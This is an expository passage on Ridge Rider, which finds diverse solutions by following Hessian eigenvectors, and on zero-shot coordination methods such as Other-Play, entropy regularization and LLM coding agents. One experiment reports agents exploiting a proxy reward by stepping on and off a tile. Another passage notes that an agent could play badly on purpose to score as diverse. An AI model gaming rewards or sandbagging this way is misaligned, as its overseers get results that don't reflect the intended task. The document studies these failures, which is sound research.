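Suppose a network has 64 hidden units, each with one incoming weight uᵢ and one outgoing weight vᵢ, so that its output is the sum of uᵢvᵢx, and it is trained to output 1 when x is 1. The bound allows at most 128 − 2 × 62 = 4 distinct eigenvalues, but at zero weights there are only two, −1 and +1. All 64 ridges have eigenvalue −1 and differ only in which hidden unit learns the task, so the search can follow one and ignore the rest. The shared eigenvalue also helps separate training runs reach the same solution in coordination games.

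### What the theory guarantees

After a step of length α from the saddle along an eigenvector e with eigenvalue λ, the gradient is about αλe. In the example, the slope along y at (0, 0.1) is about −0.1, so continuing along y lowers the loss. For small steps, the loss keeps falling as long as the eigenvalue stays negative and the directions taken at different times have positive inner products with each other.

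A second guarantee covers rides already under way. If the ridge is sufficiently aligned with the gradient, and the step is small compared with the gap between the eigenvalue being followed and its neighbours, the loss is certain to fall over two steps. The gap matters because eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can turn quickly as the weights change. In the example, the gap vanishes at y = 0.72, so the guarantee does not apply there, although the ride still passes through without trouble. The guarantee also does not apply wherever symmetries make eigenvalues equal.

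Both results concern whether the loss falls, and neither shows that following two different ridges leads to different solutions. One referee tried random cubic functions of two variables and found that rides sometimes moved apart and sometimes came together. The meta-reviewer of Parker-Holder and colleagues' paper praised the idea's novelty but said the paper lacked a mathematical account of diversity, the method's main purpose. This criticism seems fair, and without such an account the case for Ridge Rider depends on experiments.

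### Avoiding the full Hessian

The Hessian of a model with a million weights has 10¹² entries, so computing all its eigenvectors after each step is impractical. The approximate version of Ridge Rider uses *Hessian-vector products* instead. The product Hv is the gradient of the single number ∇L · v, and standard software can compute it without storing H.

Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H stretches it most along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. If the eigenvalues are −4 and −1, five multiplications stretch the first component 1,024 times as much as the second. Ridge Rider uses this *power method*, or the related but faster Lanczos method, to find ridges at a branching point.

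After each step along a ridge, the algorithm updates its estimates of e and λ by gradient descent on

‖He/λ − e‖²

with e scaled to length 1. This quantity is zero exactly when e is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The previous values are usually a good starting point, and the estimate of e converges exponentially fast if the eigenvalues are well separated.

### Reward trees and handwritten digits

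The clearest test of diversity uses a decision tree. An agent goes left or right at each node until it reaches an endpoint worth 10 or −1 points. The agent can get the maximum score by always reaching any one of the 10-point endpoints, so each of them is a separate, equally good solution.

Parker-Holder and colleagues generated 20 trees at each of four depths, from 4 to 10. Ridge Rider often found over 90% of the solutions. Gradient descent found at most 50%, whether it started from random policies or from the saddle, and following random directions from the saddle also worked poorly. Every method had the same number of steps, but this favours Ridge Rider, whose steps need more compute because they require the Hessian's eigenvectors.

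On trees of depth 12, a simpler version of Ridge Rider that kept following the original eigenvectors did about as well as the full method, so the starting directions may explain much of the success on this task. Ridge Rider still outperformed an ordinary reinforcement-learning baseline when it had to estimate the loss from 100 sampled attempts, most clearly on the smaller trees.

On MNIST, the approximate version trained a small network with 128 hidden units per layer to about 98% accuracy on both training and test images. Updating the eigenvector was essential here. With the eigenvector held fixed, a search over 2,000 settings never exceeded 90% accuracy, which is no better than a linear classifier. Following random directions gave at most 30% accuracy, even when the researchers made sure each one initially lowered the loss.

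The first ridge also influenced which digits the network learned first. Ridges with the most negative curvature led it to learn 0 and 1 first, later ones 2 and 3, and those beyond about the thirtieth 8. This is good evidence that ridges correspond to different features, but weaker evidence that they lead to different final solutions, because networks that learn the digits in a different order may still classify them the same way in the end. The MNIST version also followed a single randomly chosen ridge at each branching point, so the experiment did not test the full tree search on a neural network.

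### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and others designed Colored MNIST so that the colour of a digit predicts its label better than its shape does in training, but misleads at test time. The version used for Ridge Rider has two training sets of 25,000 images and a test set of 10,000, built as follows:

1. Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%. Shape now predicts the label correctly 75% of the time at best.
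3. Colour the digit red for label 1 and green for label 0, then swap the colour with probability 20% in the first training set, 10% in the second and 90% in the test set.

A classifier that uses only colour scores 80% on the first training set and 90% on the second, but only 10% on the test set. A perfect shape classifier scores 75% on all three.

| Method | Training accuracy, % | Test accuracy, % |
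|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4 | 17.8 |
| Ridge Rider | 65.5 | 58.4 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 69.7 | 65.7 |
| Perfect shape classifier | 75 | 75 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 |

*Invariant risk minimisation* adds a penalty that favours features on which the same classifier is best in every training set. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe Ridge Rider's accuracy as in line with such methods. Its test accuracy is well above guessing, but its 95% confidence interval does not overlap with that of invariant risk minimisation. The Ridge Rider figures are also from its peak, after nine steps along the ridge, so they may slightly overstate its accuracy.

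Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so a model that relies on colour gets a lower training loss. Standard training would therefore fail here even without an implicit bias. Ridge Rider could find the shape solution only with extra information about which training set each image came from.

To use that information, Parker-Holder and colleagues divided the network into an early part, which extracts features, and a later part, where Ridge Rider follows the eigenvectors. They added one loss to find a direction of negative curvature with the same eigenvalue in both training sets, and another to make the two Hessians agree in random directions. Gradient descent on these losses adjusts the early part before Ridge Rider starts and again after each of its steps.

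A simple case shows why this favours shape. Suppose the later part is a two-layer linear network, labels and features are +1 or −1, and the early part passes on only one feature. The curvature at zero weights is then minus the correlation between that feature and the label. For colour, it is −0.6 in the first training set and −0.8 in the second. For shape, it is −0.5 in both, so shape's ridge is less steep than colour's but consistent across the two sets.

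The result therefore supports looking for curvature that stays the same across conditions. It is much weaker evidence for following ridges of an ordinary loss, since the added losses may account for most of the improvement.

### Cost and noise

Another referee pointed out that the exact method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights at every step, and might need to store as many copies of the network as there are weights. Hessian-vector products and symmetries reduce the time and memory needed, but the approximate method still requires a lot of computing resources. In *Goodhart's law, diversity and a series of seemingly unrelated toy problems*, Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2020) raised the objection that noise in the Hessian would require many samples, and agreed with it.

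Lorraine and colleagues later measured how much computation the method took on MNIST by counting Hessian-vector products. Their version finds ridges using the matrix I − ηH, whose largest eigenvalues correspond to the most negative eigenvalues of H.

| Hessian-vector products | Original method, % accuracy | Improved method, % accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 | 19 |
| 100,000 | 83 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 91 | 93 |

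Ordinary gradient descent easily reaches 100% training accuracy on the same network. Lorraine and colleagues stress that the comparison was meant to test how efficiently each method follows eigenvectors, not to produce a strong classifier. Even so, a method that needs a million Hessian-vector products to reach 93% accuracy on MNIST is far from everyday use.

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) reports directions of negative curvature throughout language-model pretraining, but they are weak compared with the largest positive curvature, which makes them harder to isolate. Suppose the most negative eigenvalue is 1% as large as the top positive one, and most of the others are near zero. Shifting the Hessian can make the negative eigenvalue dominant, but each multiplication then enlarges its direction by only about 1% more than the others, so a hundredfold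 separation takes around 460 multiplications. The Lanczos method needs fewer, but estimates from a single small batch would still be noisy.

### Games with more than one loss

In many games, each player adjusts its own weights to reduce its own loss. The combined matrix of second derivatives is generally not symmetric, so its eigenvalues can be complex. For example, if one player chooses u to minimise uv and the other chooses v to minimise −uv, the matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), with eigenvalues ±i. Gradient flow circles the origin forever, and Ridge Rider has no real eigenvector to follow.

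Lorraine and colleagues therefore look for *bifurcations*, places where a small change in the weights changes the outcome of training. With a single loss, these are the saddle points, but with several players they can occur elsewhere, so minimising the gradient is not enough to find them.

To detect a bifurcation, the researchers measure how fast neighbouring training paths separate. Let J be the matrix that describes how one step of the optimiser changes a small displacement. For a displacement d of length 1, they average

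ln(dᵀJᵀJd)

over the first k steps. This is a finite version of the *Lyapunov exponent* from the theory of dynamical systems. At the origin of the two-variable example with η = 0.01, it is 0.078 along x and 0.020 along y, so the direction of fastest separation is the first ridge.

*Generalised Ridge Rider* adjusts the starting point by gradient ascent on this exponent, moves away from that point in opposite directions, and then trains each branch with an optimiser suited to the game. It can branch again if training stops where paths still separate.

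They tested it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each player's loss is 2 if both always defect and 1 if both cooperate, for example by copying each other's last move. One of the optimisers, LOLA, lets each player account for how its opponent learns.

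| Search | First player's loss across solutions |
|---|---|
| Generalised Ridge Rider, then gradient descent | 1.000 to 2.000 |
| Generalised Ridge Rider, then LOLA | 1.000 to 2.000 |
| 20 random starts, gradient descent | 1.997 to 1.998 |
| 20 random starts, LOLA | 1.000 to 1.396 |
| Branching from an untuned random start | 2.000 |

With gradient descent, 20 random starts led only to defection, but branching from a tuned starting point also found cooperation. The last row suggests that choosing the starting point mattered more than branching itself. If the only goal is cooperation, LOLA with random starts was enough.

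Lorraine and colleagues also applied the exponent to small generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces data and another tries to distinguish it from real data. An ensemble of five GANs from different branches fitted a simple distribution better than the best single GAN. The branches may have learned different parts of the data, though ensembles often beat single models anyway. In *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning*, a thesis that includes this work, Lorraine (2023) acknowledges that scaling to GANs is difficult, especially when optimising the exponent, and that the method still needs strong applications. The method also has no guarantees when training is noisy.

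### Attempts at larger scale

No published work appears to have used Ridge Rider to find diverse solutions in a large modern network, but researchers have scaled up some of the tools it needs. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) argues that measuring sharpness directly takes too much compute for large language models. It introduces a measure that needs less and applies it to models with up to 7 billion weights. *Taming Curvature* (2026) tracks the top eigenvector in large transformers by starting each estimate from the previous step's estimate, much as Ridge Rider does. However, it does this to stabilize training, and a large positive eigenvalue is easier to follow than a small negative one.

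Penalties are a simpler way to find alternative solutions. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) penalised a new network if a linear function could predict its internal activity from that of normally trained networks. The resulting networks solved the same tasks differently and sometimes did better on difficult or out-of-distribution versions.

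*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to Ridge Rider, but takes almost the opposite approach. It starts from a trained network and looks for directions in which the network's outputs barely change. The method takes a step along these flat directions, uses a few steps of gradient descent to restore the original outputs, and recomputes the directions when the outputs drift too far. The user can also steer the search towards a chosen property.

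In a vision transformer with 22 million weights, the search changed the weights by only 1.3% in total length and lost less than 1% of ImageNet accuracy. Yet the network's internal representations became less similar to the original's than an untrained transformer's are. This shows that a network can compute nearly the same answers in a very different way. Because the search deliberately preserves the outputs, the result doesn't show that the new version avoids the original's shortcuts.

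Their reinforcement-learning experiment comes closer to that goal because it preserves the reward instead of the outputs. In a simple boat-racing game, an agent is supposed to go round a track, and a stand-in reward gives 3 points for entering certain tiles clockwise. All ten trained agents followed the track. Huang and colleagues then searched for different behaviour that preserved the stand-in reward. The three agents that changed most ended up stepping on and off a single tile, which earned the reward without progress round the track.

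This search can expose a flaw in a reward before training happens to exploit it. But it explores only the region around one trained solution, and the match in outputs or reward may not hold in situations the search did not sample.

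## Zero-shot coordination: finding solutions that strangers share

Agents that train together can settle on conventions that no outsider knows. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, pose the problem of training agents to avoid such conventions. In their setup, several developers each train a team for the same cooperative game. The developers may agree beforehand on a training method, but not on the strategy it should produce. An agent from one team then plays with an agent from another, without any practice games.

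In *self-play* training, agents learn only by playing within their own team. The self-play score J is what such a team earns together, and the *cross-play* score is what agents from separate training runs earn when paired for the first time. For two teams A and B with two players each,

cross-play = ½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

where A₁ is team A's first player and B₂ is team B's second. Self-play training works well in chess and Go because optimal strategies are interchangeable in two-player games with strictly opposed interests. In a cooperative game, two optimal strategies can be useless together.

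### Ten levers and a stranger

Parker-Holder and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. Seven levers are worth 1, two are worth 0.8 and one is worth 0.6. Nothing else distinguishes the levers, so a player can't, for instance, choose the leftmost one and expect a stranger to do the same.

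| Levers | Score with a training partner | Expected score if a stranger picks from the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Seven that pay 1 | 1 | 1/7, or 0.14 |
| Two that pay 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| One that pays 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The best choice with a stranger is therefore the lever that pays least.

Self-play training moves away from that lever. A lever is worth its payoff times the probability that the partner pulls it. If both players start by pulling each lever 10% of the time, the best levers are worth 0.1 and the worst is worth 0.06, so training shifts probability towards the seven that pay 1. If one of these seven happens to start at 11%, it is worth 0.11, so both players pull it more often, which raises its value further. Small random differences therefore determine which of the seven the players settle on, as they do between competing attention heads. Training settles on each of the seven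 equally often, so two separate runs agree only one time in seven.

The right choice also depends on how the partner prepared. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that the best response to partners trained by self-play is to pick at random among the highest-scoring levers. Those partners never choose the 0.6 lever, so choosing it would always score zero. Zero-shot coordination assumes that the partner has also prepared to meet strangers. That is reasonable when developers agree on a method, but less so when the partner is a person.

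### Averaging over symmetries

*Other-Play*, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, changes the training objective. It requires a list Φ of the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave every payoff unchanged. It then looks for the policies (rules for choosing actions) that maximise

average over φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after relabelling. In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the seven best levers among themselves and swap the two that pay 0.8. A team that always pulls one particular lever paying 1 now scores 1/7 in training, because the relabelling sends the partner to each of the seven equally often. The 0.6 lever has no equivalents, so it still scores 0.6 and wins. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling of its observations and actions in every training game.

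Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about the cards' colours or numbers, and the team earns up to 25 points by playing cards of each colour in order. Swapping the five colours leaves the game unchanged, so Other-Play used these swaps as its symmetries. For each method, they trained 12 models with four network designs.

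| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are nearly identical, but cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. Under standard training, one agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". In the prediction task, agents judged whether each of their cards was playable. This helped more than Other-Play did alone, probably because it tied the agents' behaviour to what the hints literally reveal.

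With Other-Play, agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with partners from other runs, but cross-play scores fell as the networks became more complicated. Some private conventions also survived. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours cannot disrupt this convention because it treats them all alike.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On the same shuffled deck, the Other-Play agent's team did better in 15 of 20 comparisons and worse in 3. The test was small, but it suggests that removing arbitrary conventions can help agents coordinate with people as well as with other programs.

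### When symmetries are unknown or not enough

Other-Play needs someone to supply the symmetries. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) instead learn approximate symmetries by searching for relabellings that turn good policies into other good policies. This covers more cases than exact symmetries do. For example, if two choices give the same total reward at different times, swapping them changes the game's rules but not the expected score. Muglich and colleagues report better cross-play than with exact symmetries, although their search may miss some symmetries.

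A second problem remains even with a complete list. Treutlein and colleagues illustrate it with a game that has two identical levers and two rounds. In each round, the players gain 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other pulled. They can only guess in the first round, so they match half the time. If they matched, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they didn't match, they have to guess again.

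Repeating and switching each give an expected total of 0.5, and both are optimal under Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, then after matching in the first round they always fail in the second, so their expected total is −0.5. If separate runs learn the two strategies equally often, the average cross-play score is zero. Hu and colleagues argued informally that Other-Play is the best method developers could agree on, but they assumed that only one optimum remains. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that this problem partly explains the gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play in the second row of the Hanabi table.

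They also found a fix, in which every developer trains several policies with Other-Play, scores them with the same randomly initialised neural network, and keeps the one with the highest score. They proved that consistent tie-breaking of this kind is optimal when players share a method but no labels. In experiments, choosing among up to 32 policies this way brought cross-play close to the optimum. However, the shared random network is itself an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. They concluded that the definition of the problem was at fault, and proposed letting developers share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds.

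In some games, players have nothing to coordinate on once arbitrary conventions are removed. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must pick the same one of five cards. Other-Play removes conventions such as "always pick green" but puts nothing in their place, so the players match one time in five. The paper's method shows each agent which parts of the image its partner's network weights most heavily, and trains it to focus on the objects its partner will attend to next. This gave the best cross-play results in the card game and in two harder games. But it opens a channel between the players, so it solves a somewhat easier problem than coordinating without one.

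### Agreeing on a ridge in advance

Ridge Rider, which follows eigenvectors of the Hessian away from a saddle point, can find the 0.6 lever without a list of symmetries. If the two players pull lever i with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, and its payoff is rᵢ, the loss is −Σ rᵢpᵢqᵢ. Without the constraint that each player's probabilities sum to 1, the Hessian's negative eigenvalues are −1 (seven times), −0.8 (twice) and −0.6 (once). Each belongs to the direction that raises both players' probability of pulling one lever. The constraint changes these values, but the seven best levers still produce a repeated eigenvalue.

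When several directions share an eigenvalue, any mixture of them is an eigenvector too, so nothing in the game determines which one a program lists first. A direction with its own eigenvalue, by contrast, has the same place in every run's list. Parker-Holder and colleagues turn this into a procedure:

1. The developers agree on which fingerprints, or sequences of ridge choices, to explore.
2. Each developer runs the search several times for each fingerprint and measures cross-play among the resulting policies.
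3. Each developer keeps a policy from the fingerprint with the highest cross-play score.

In the experiment, following one ridge led every run to the 0.6 lever, giving a cross-play reward of 0.6. Following the ridges that led to levers with higher rewards gave a lower cross-play reward, because separate runs reached different levers in the same group. The procedure therefore picks the 0.6 lever, and two developers who follow it coordinate perfectly.

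Testing policies against each other would not have been enough, because ordinary self-play training could produce a thousand candidates without any of them pulling the 0.6 lever, leaving no better policy to choose. The repeated runs also need to break ties as independently as strangers would. If one developer's software always listed the seven equal directions in the same order, that developer would measure perfect cross-play and still fail with someone else's agent. The game is also a very small test, with ten levers and no observations. The experiment shows that the idea works when a program can compute every eigenvector exactly, but it doesn't show that the idea would work in Hanabi.

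### Enough randomness leaves one solution

A simpler approach is to reward randomness during training. The *entropy* of a policy, −Σ p ln p over its action probabilities, is largest when all actions are equally likely. Reinforcement-learning methods often add the entropy, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the objective to encourage exploration. This is explicit regularisation because it changes which policies are optimal.

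Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) proved in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that every finite cooperative game has a threshold for the entropy regularization coefficient above which training reaches the same policies from every starting point. Those policies respect all the game's symmetries, and the method doesn't require anyone to know what the symmetries are.

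They illustrate this with a game in which each player picks one of three actions. The table gives the shared payoff.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play training finds either "both choose 1" or "both choose 2", and each scores 2. When agents from two runs that settled on different choices are paired, they score −2, so the average over many pairs is zero, while action 3 guarantees a score of 1.

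We can estimate the threshold. With the entropy term, training can stop only where each action's probability is proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected payoff. Suppose a player picks actions 1 and 2 with probabilities m + δ and m − δ, a slight lean towards action 1. For the partner, action 1 is then worth 8δ more than action 2, and the partner responds with a lean of about 4mδ/α. If α is below 4m, each response is larger than the lean that caused it, so the lean grows until the players settle on a convention. If α is above 4m, the lean dies out. At the threshold, action 3 is e^(1/2), or 1.65, times as likely as each of the others, which gives m = 0.27 and α = 1.10. This agrees with the experiments, which put the threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

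At the threshold, the players choose action 3 only 45% of the time and average 0.70 points. After training, Forkel and colleagues therefore make the players always take their most probable action, which here is action 3 and scores 1 point.

The theorem covers policies stored as a table of probabilities and trained with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. An earlier version also covered noisy gradients and finite steps, but the authors found a mistake in that part of the proof and now state the broader result as a conjecture. The form of the entropy bonus also matters. A common variant also rewards actions that lead to later situations with high entropy. Suppose scoring 2 in the three-action game opened a second round with ten meaningless options. Under this variant, raising α would strengthen the incentive to settle on action 1 or action 2, because doing so lets the players reach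 the extra round.

Raising the coefficient had a large effect in Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues used independent PPO, a standard method in which each agent improves its own policy by gradient steps, and compared a coefficient of 0.01 with one of 0.05 (0.08 with five players).

| Players | Self-play, low α | Cross-play, low α | Self-play, high α | Cross-play, high α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
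| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With two players, changing only this setting beat the previous best cross-play score of 24.30, which came from a version of *off-belief learning*. This specialised method trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them. The choice of network again mattered, as networks that use only the latest observation needed a much higher coefficient than networks with a longer memory.

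High-entropy training fails when the safe strategy depends on a partner who rarely makes mistakes. In one game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is, for 10 points if right and −10 if wrong. Alice can signal without penalty by switching a light on or off, reveal the pet for a penalty, or end the game for 1 point. The light signal earns 10 points for a team with an agreed code, but strangers have none. When the penalty for revealing is 3 points, high-entropy training finds the best safe strategy, revealing the pet for a total of 7 points. When the penalty is 8, revealing earns 2 points if Bob guesses correctly. If he always guesses, he must be right more than 95% of the time for revealing to beat ending the game. At the entropy coefficients needed to prevent private codes, Bob acts too randomly for that, and Alice learns to end the game for 1 point.

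Something similar happened in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players peek at hidden cards and move them into groups of the same colour. Cross-play scores matched self-play scores only when the coefficient was so high that the agents no longer learned to play well.

### Training with many partners

Another approach leaves the arbitrary conventions in place and trains an agent to cope with many of them. It first builds a population of partners and then trains an agent to do well with all of them. Methods differ mainly in how they make the partners different:

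- *Fictitious co-play*, by Strouse and others (2021), uses no diversity score. It takes partners from separate self-play runs and adds copies saved earlier in training, which stand in for less skilled players.
- *Trajectory diversity*, by Lupu and others (2021), rewards partners for producing different records of play. Its score is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how well an observer could tell from a game record which partner played. For two partners, it ranges from 0 if they play identically to ln 2, about 0.69, if their records never coincide.
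- Charakorn and others (2023) train *incompatible policies*. Each new partner must score well with its own team but badly with the partners already in the population.

Trajectory diversity can reward differences that don't matter. For example, two cooks who walk round a table in opposite directions produce different trajectories but may work together well. A low cross-play score is a better sign of a difference that matters, but an agent can get one by detecting an unfamiliar partner and then playing badly on purpose. Rewarding disagreement between image classifiers has a similar weakness.

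Even a perfectly diverse population would not solve the lever game. If the population contains one partner for each of the ten levers, the best response to a randomly chosen partner is to pull a lever with a reward of 1. This gives an expected reward of 0.1, compared with 0.06 for the lever with a reward of 0.6. Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi without getting high cross-play scores, and noted afterwards that this method was bound to fail in the lever game. A population should be more useful in games where an agent can watch its partner and adapt, which the lever game doesn't allow.

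It is also hard to know whether a population resembles the partners an agent will meet. Varying random seeds, networks and training lengths produces partners that differ from each other, but they may all differ from people in the same way. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, so they prefer to test with bots that imitate human play. They also compile results for three population methods on Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes while each sees only part of the situation. Across six kitchen layouts, fictitious co-play scored between 1 and 46 in cross-play. This was better than plain self-play on four layouts, but self-play teams scored between 145 and 195 with their own partners.

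### Does agreement survive a different implementation?

Most of these cross-play scores come from repeated runs of one program with different random seeds, whereas real developers would each write their own program. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026), tested whether this matters for Other-Play in Yokai. They built 22 implementations that differed in details such as the type of network, the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds. Half of the implementations played too badly with their own partners to be worth testing further.

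Among the other 11, agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points in cross-play and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85. The difference is well within the statistical uncertainty, so these details hardly affected which conventions the agents learned. This is reassuring for earlier results, but one team wrote all the variants. Separate developers might interpret a method's description differently, and this test doesn't measure the effect of that.

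### Language models in simple games

Language models have knowledge that agents trained from scratch lack. They can read the rules and reason about a partner, and they may share ideas about what is natural. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested whether this is enough to coordinate with unfamiliar partners in nine very simple games. Some models chose each move directly, while others wrote a program that played the game. The prompts explained cross-play and told the models to aim for it.

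In their version of the cat-and-dog game, revealing the animal reduces the payoff by 5, so the safe strategy earns 5. Models that chose moves directly mostly did much worse. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but it still signalled, using "on" to mean cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code natural and guessed wrong.

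Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe strategy that several much stronger models missed. Telling the models that their partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 had revealed the animal about 75% of the time, but with this information it did so about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

Programs failed in a similar way. Many relied on an ordering, but not the same one. Some matched "cat", which comes first alphabetically, with the light being on. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which matched "cat" with off. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

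Models can also choose an option for its name or description rather than its payoff. In another game, they could choose a lever that paid slightly more than the rest or one marked with a big red arrow. Either would work if everyone chose it. Programs written by Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while those by Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

Hayler and colleagues gave the models a shared written principle: avoid any signal or role that could be swapped for an equivalent one. This is close to a verbal version of Other-Play's rule. With this instruction, models consistently revealed the animal, and GPT-5.2's failure rate when choosing moves directly fell in five of the nine games, but the instruction helped programs in only two. It also made agents too cautious in games where they needed to form a convention as they played.

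### Coding agents with newer models

In a paper dated 30 November 2026, Chirra and colleagues got far better results in much more complicated games. They gave a language model a description of the game, a simulator, and tools for writing and running code. The model worked for up to two hours, writing a program to play the game, testing it with a copy of itself, and revising it. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

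The language model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the policy isn't trained by gradient descent. Training shaped the model beforehand, but the model chooses the strategy by writing and testing code.

The table gives Overcooked V2 cross-play scores between programs from separate runs of the same model. The third column shows the best score among the trained methods in the comparison, which include Other-Play and the three population methods.

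| Kitchen layout | Self-play training | Best trained method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Conventions formed in play, simple | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Conventions formed in play, wide | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

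The last two layouts require partners to work out a convention during the game. The generated programs did this by signalling what they intended, checking whether the partner followed, and trying another convention if not.

In the standard nine-card version of Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3 in cross-play and Claude Fable 5.1's scored 7.0, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. When players had to remember the cards themselves, Other-Play scored zero and the two models' programs scored 6.5 and 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in a small sample of 25 games.

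Two differences could explain why these agents succeeded where those of Hayler and colleagues failed. The earlier experiments with programs used models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote each program in a single attempt. The coding agents used newer models and could test and improve their programs. Both differences seem to matter, since in the later study weaker models had lower cross-play scores, and removing the repeated revision made high scores less consistent. Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote a small population of alternative partners to test its programs against.

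But newer models aren't always better at this. Hayler and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe strategy in the cat-and-dog game far less often than GPT-5.2 when it picked moves directly. Unlike that game, the kitchen game gives agents many chances to observe a partner and recover from a mistake, so success there doesn't show that the newer agents would choose the safe strategy in the simpler game.

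The instructions also affected whether the agents found a specialised convention or a widely shared one. When Chirra and colleagues told them to maximise the self-play score instead of the cross-play score, more capable models produced programs with higher self-play scores but a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. With the cross-play instruction, more capable models produced more compatible programs.

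Separate runs of a language model share the same pretrained weights, so they are less like strangers than two networks trained from scratch. Programs by different models also worked well together, but those models probably learned from much of the same text. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchen layouts and its programs also did well on two new ones. General ideas about how people cook or take turns may still have helped, but human strangers rely on such ideas too.

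### Strangers who use a different method

In Hanabi, agreement between runs of one method can be a poor guide to how its agents play with other partners. Chirra and colleagues paired each kind of agent with bots trained on human games and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions written by human players.

| Agent | Same method | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
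| Independent PPO, low entropy | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Independent PPO, high entropy | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High entropy raised cross-play within the method by almost nine points but gave no clear benefit with either kind of outside partner. The high-entropy runs all reached the same solution, but it isn't the one people use. The coding agents scored lower among themselves, perhaps because it is hard to write a program that tracks everything a long series of hints implies. They did much better with Will-Hanabi, especially after reading its conventions.

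The hybrid combines the two approaches by training a neural network with high-entropy self-play and penalizing it when its choices differ from those of a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote after reading the conventions. The program steers training towards a convention that people already share, and the network learns to use it well through billions of steps of self-play. Paired with the bot Will-Hanabi, the hybrid scored 21.97, slightly more than the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.
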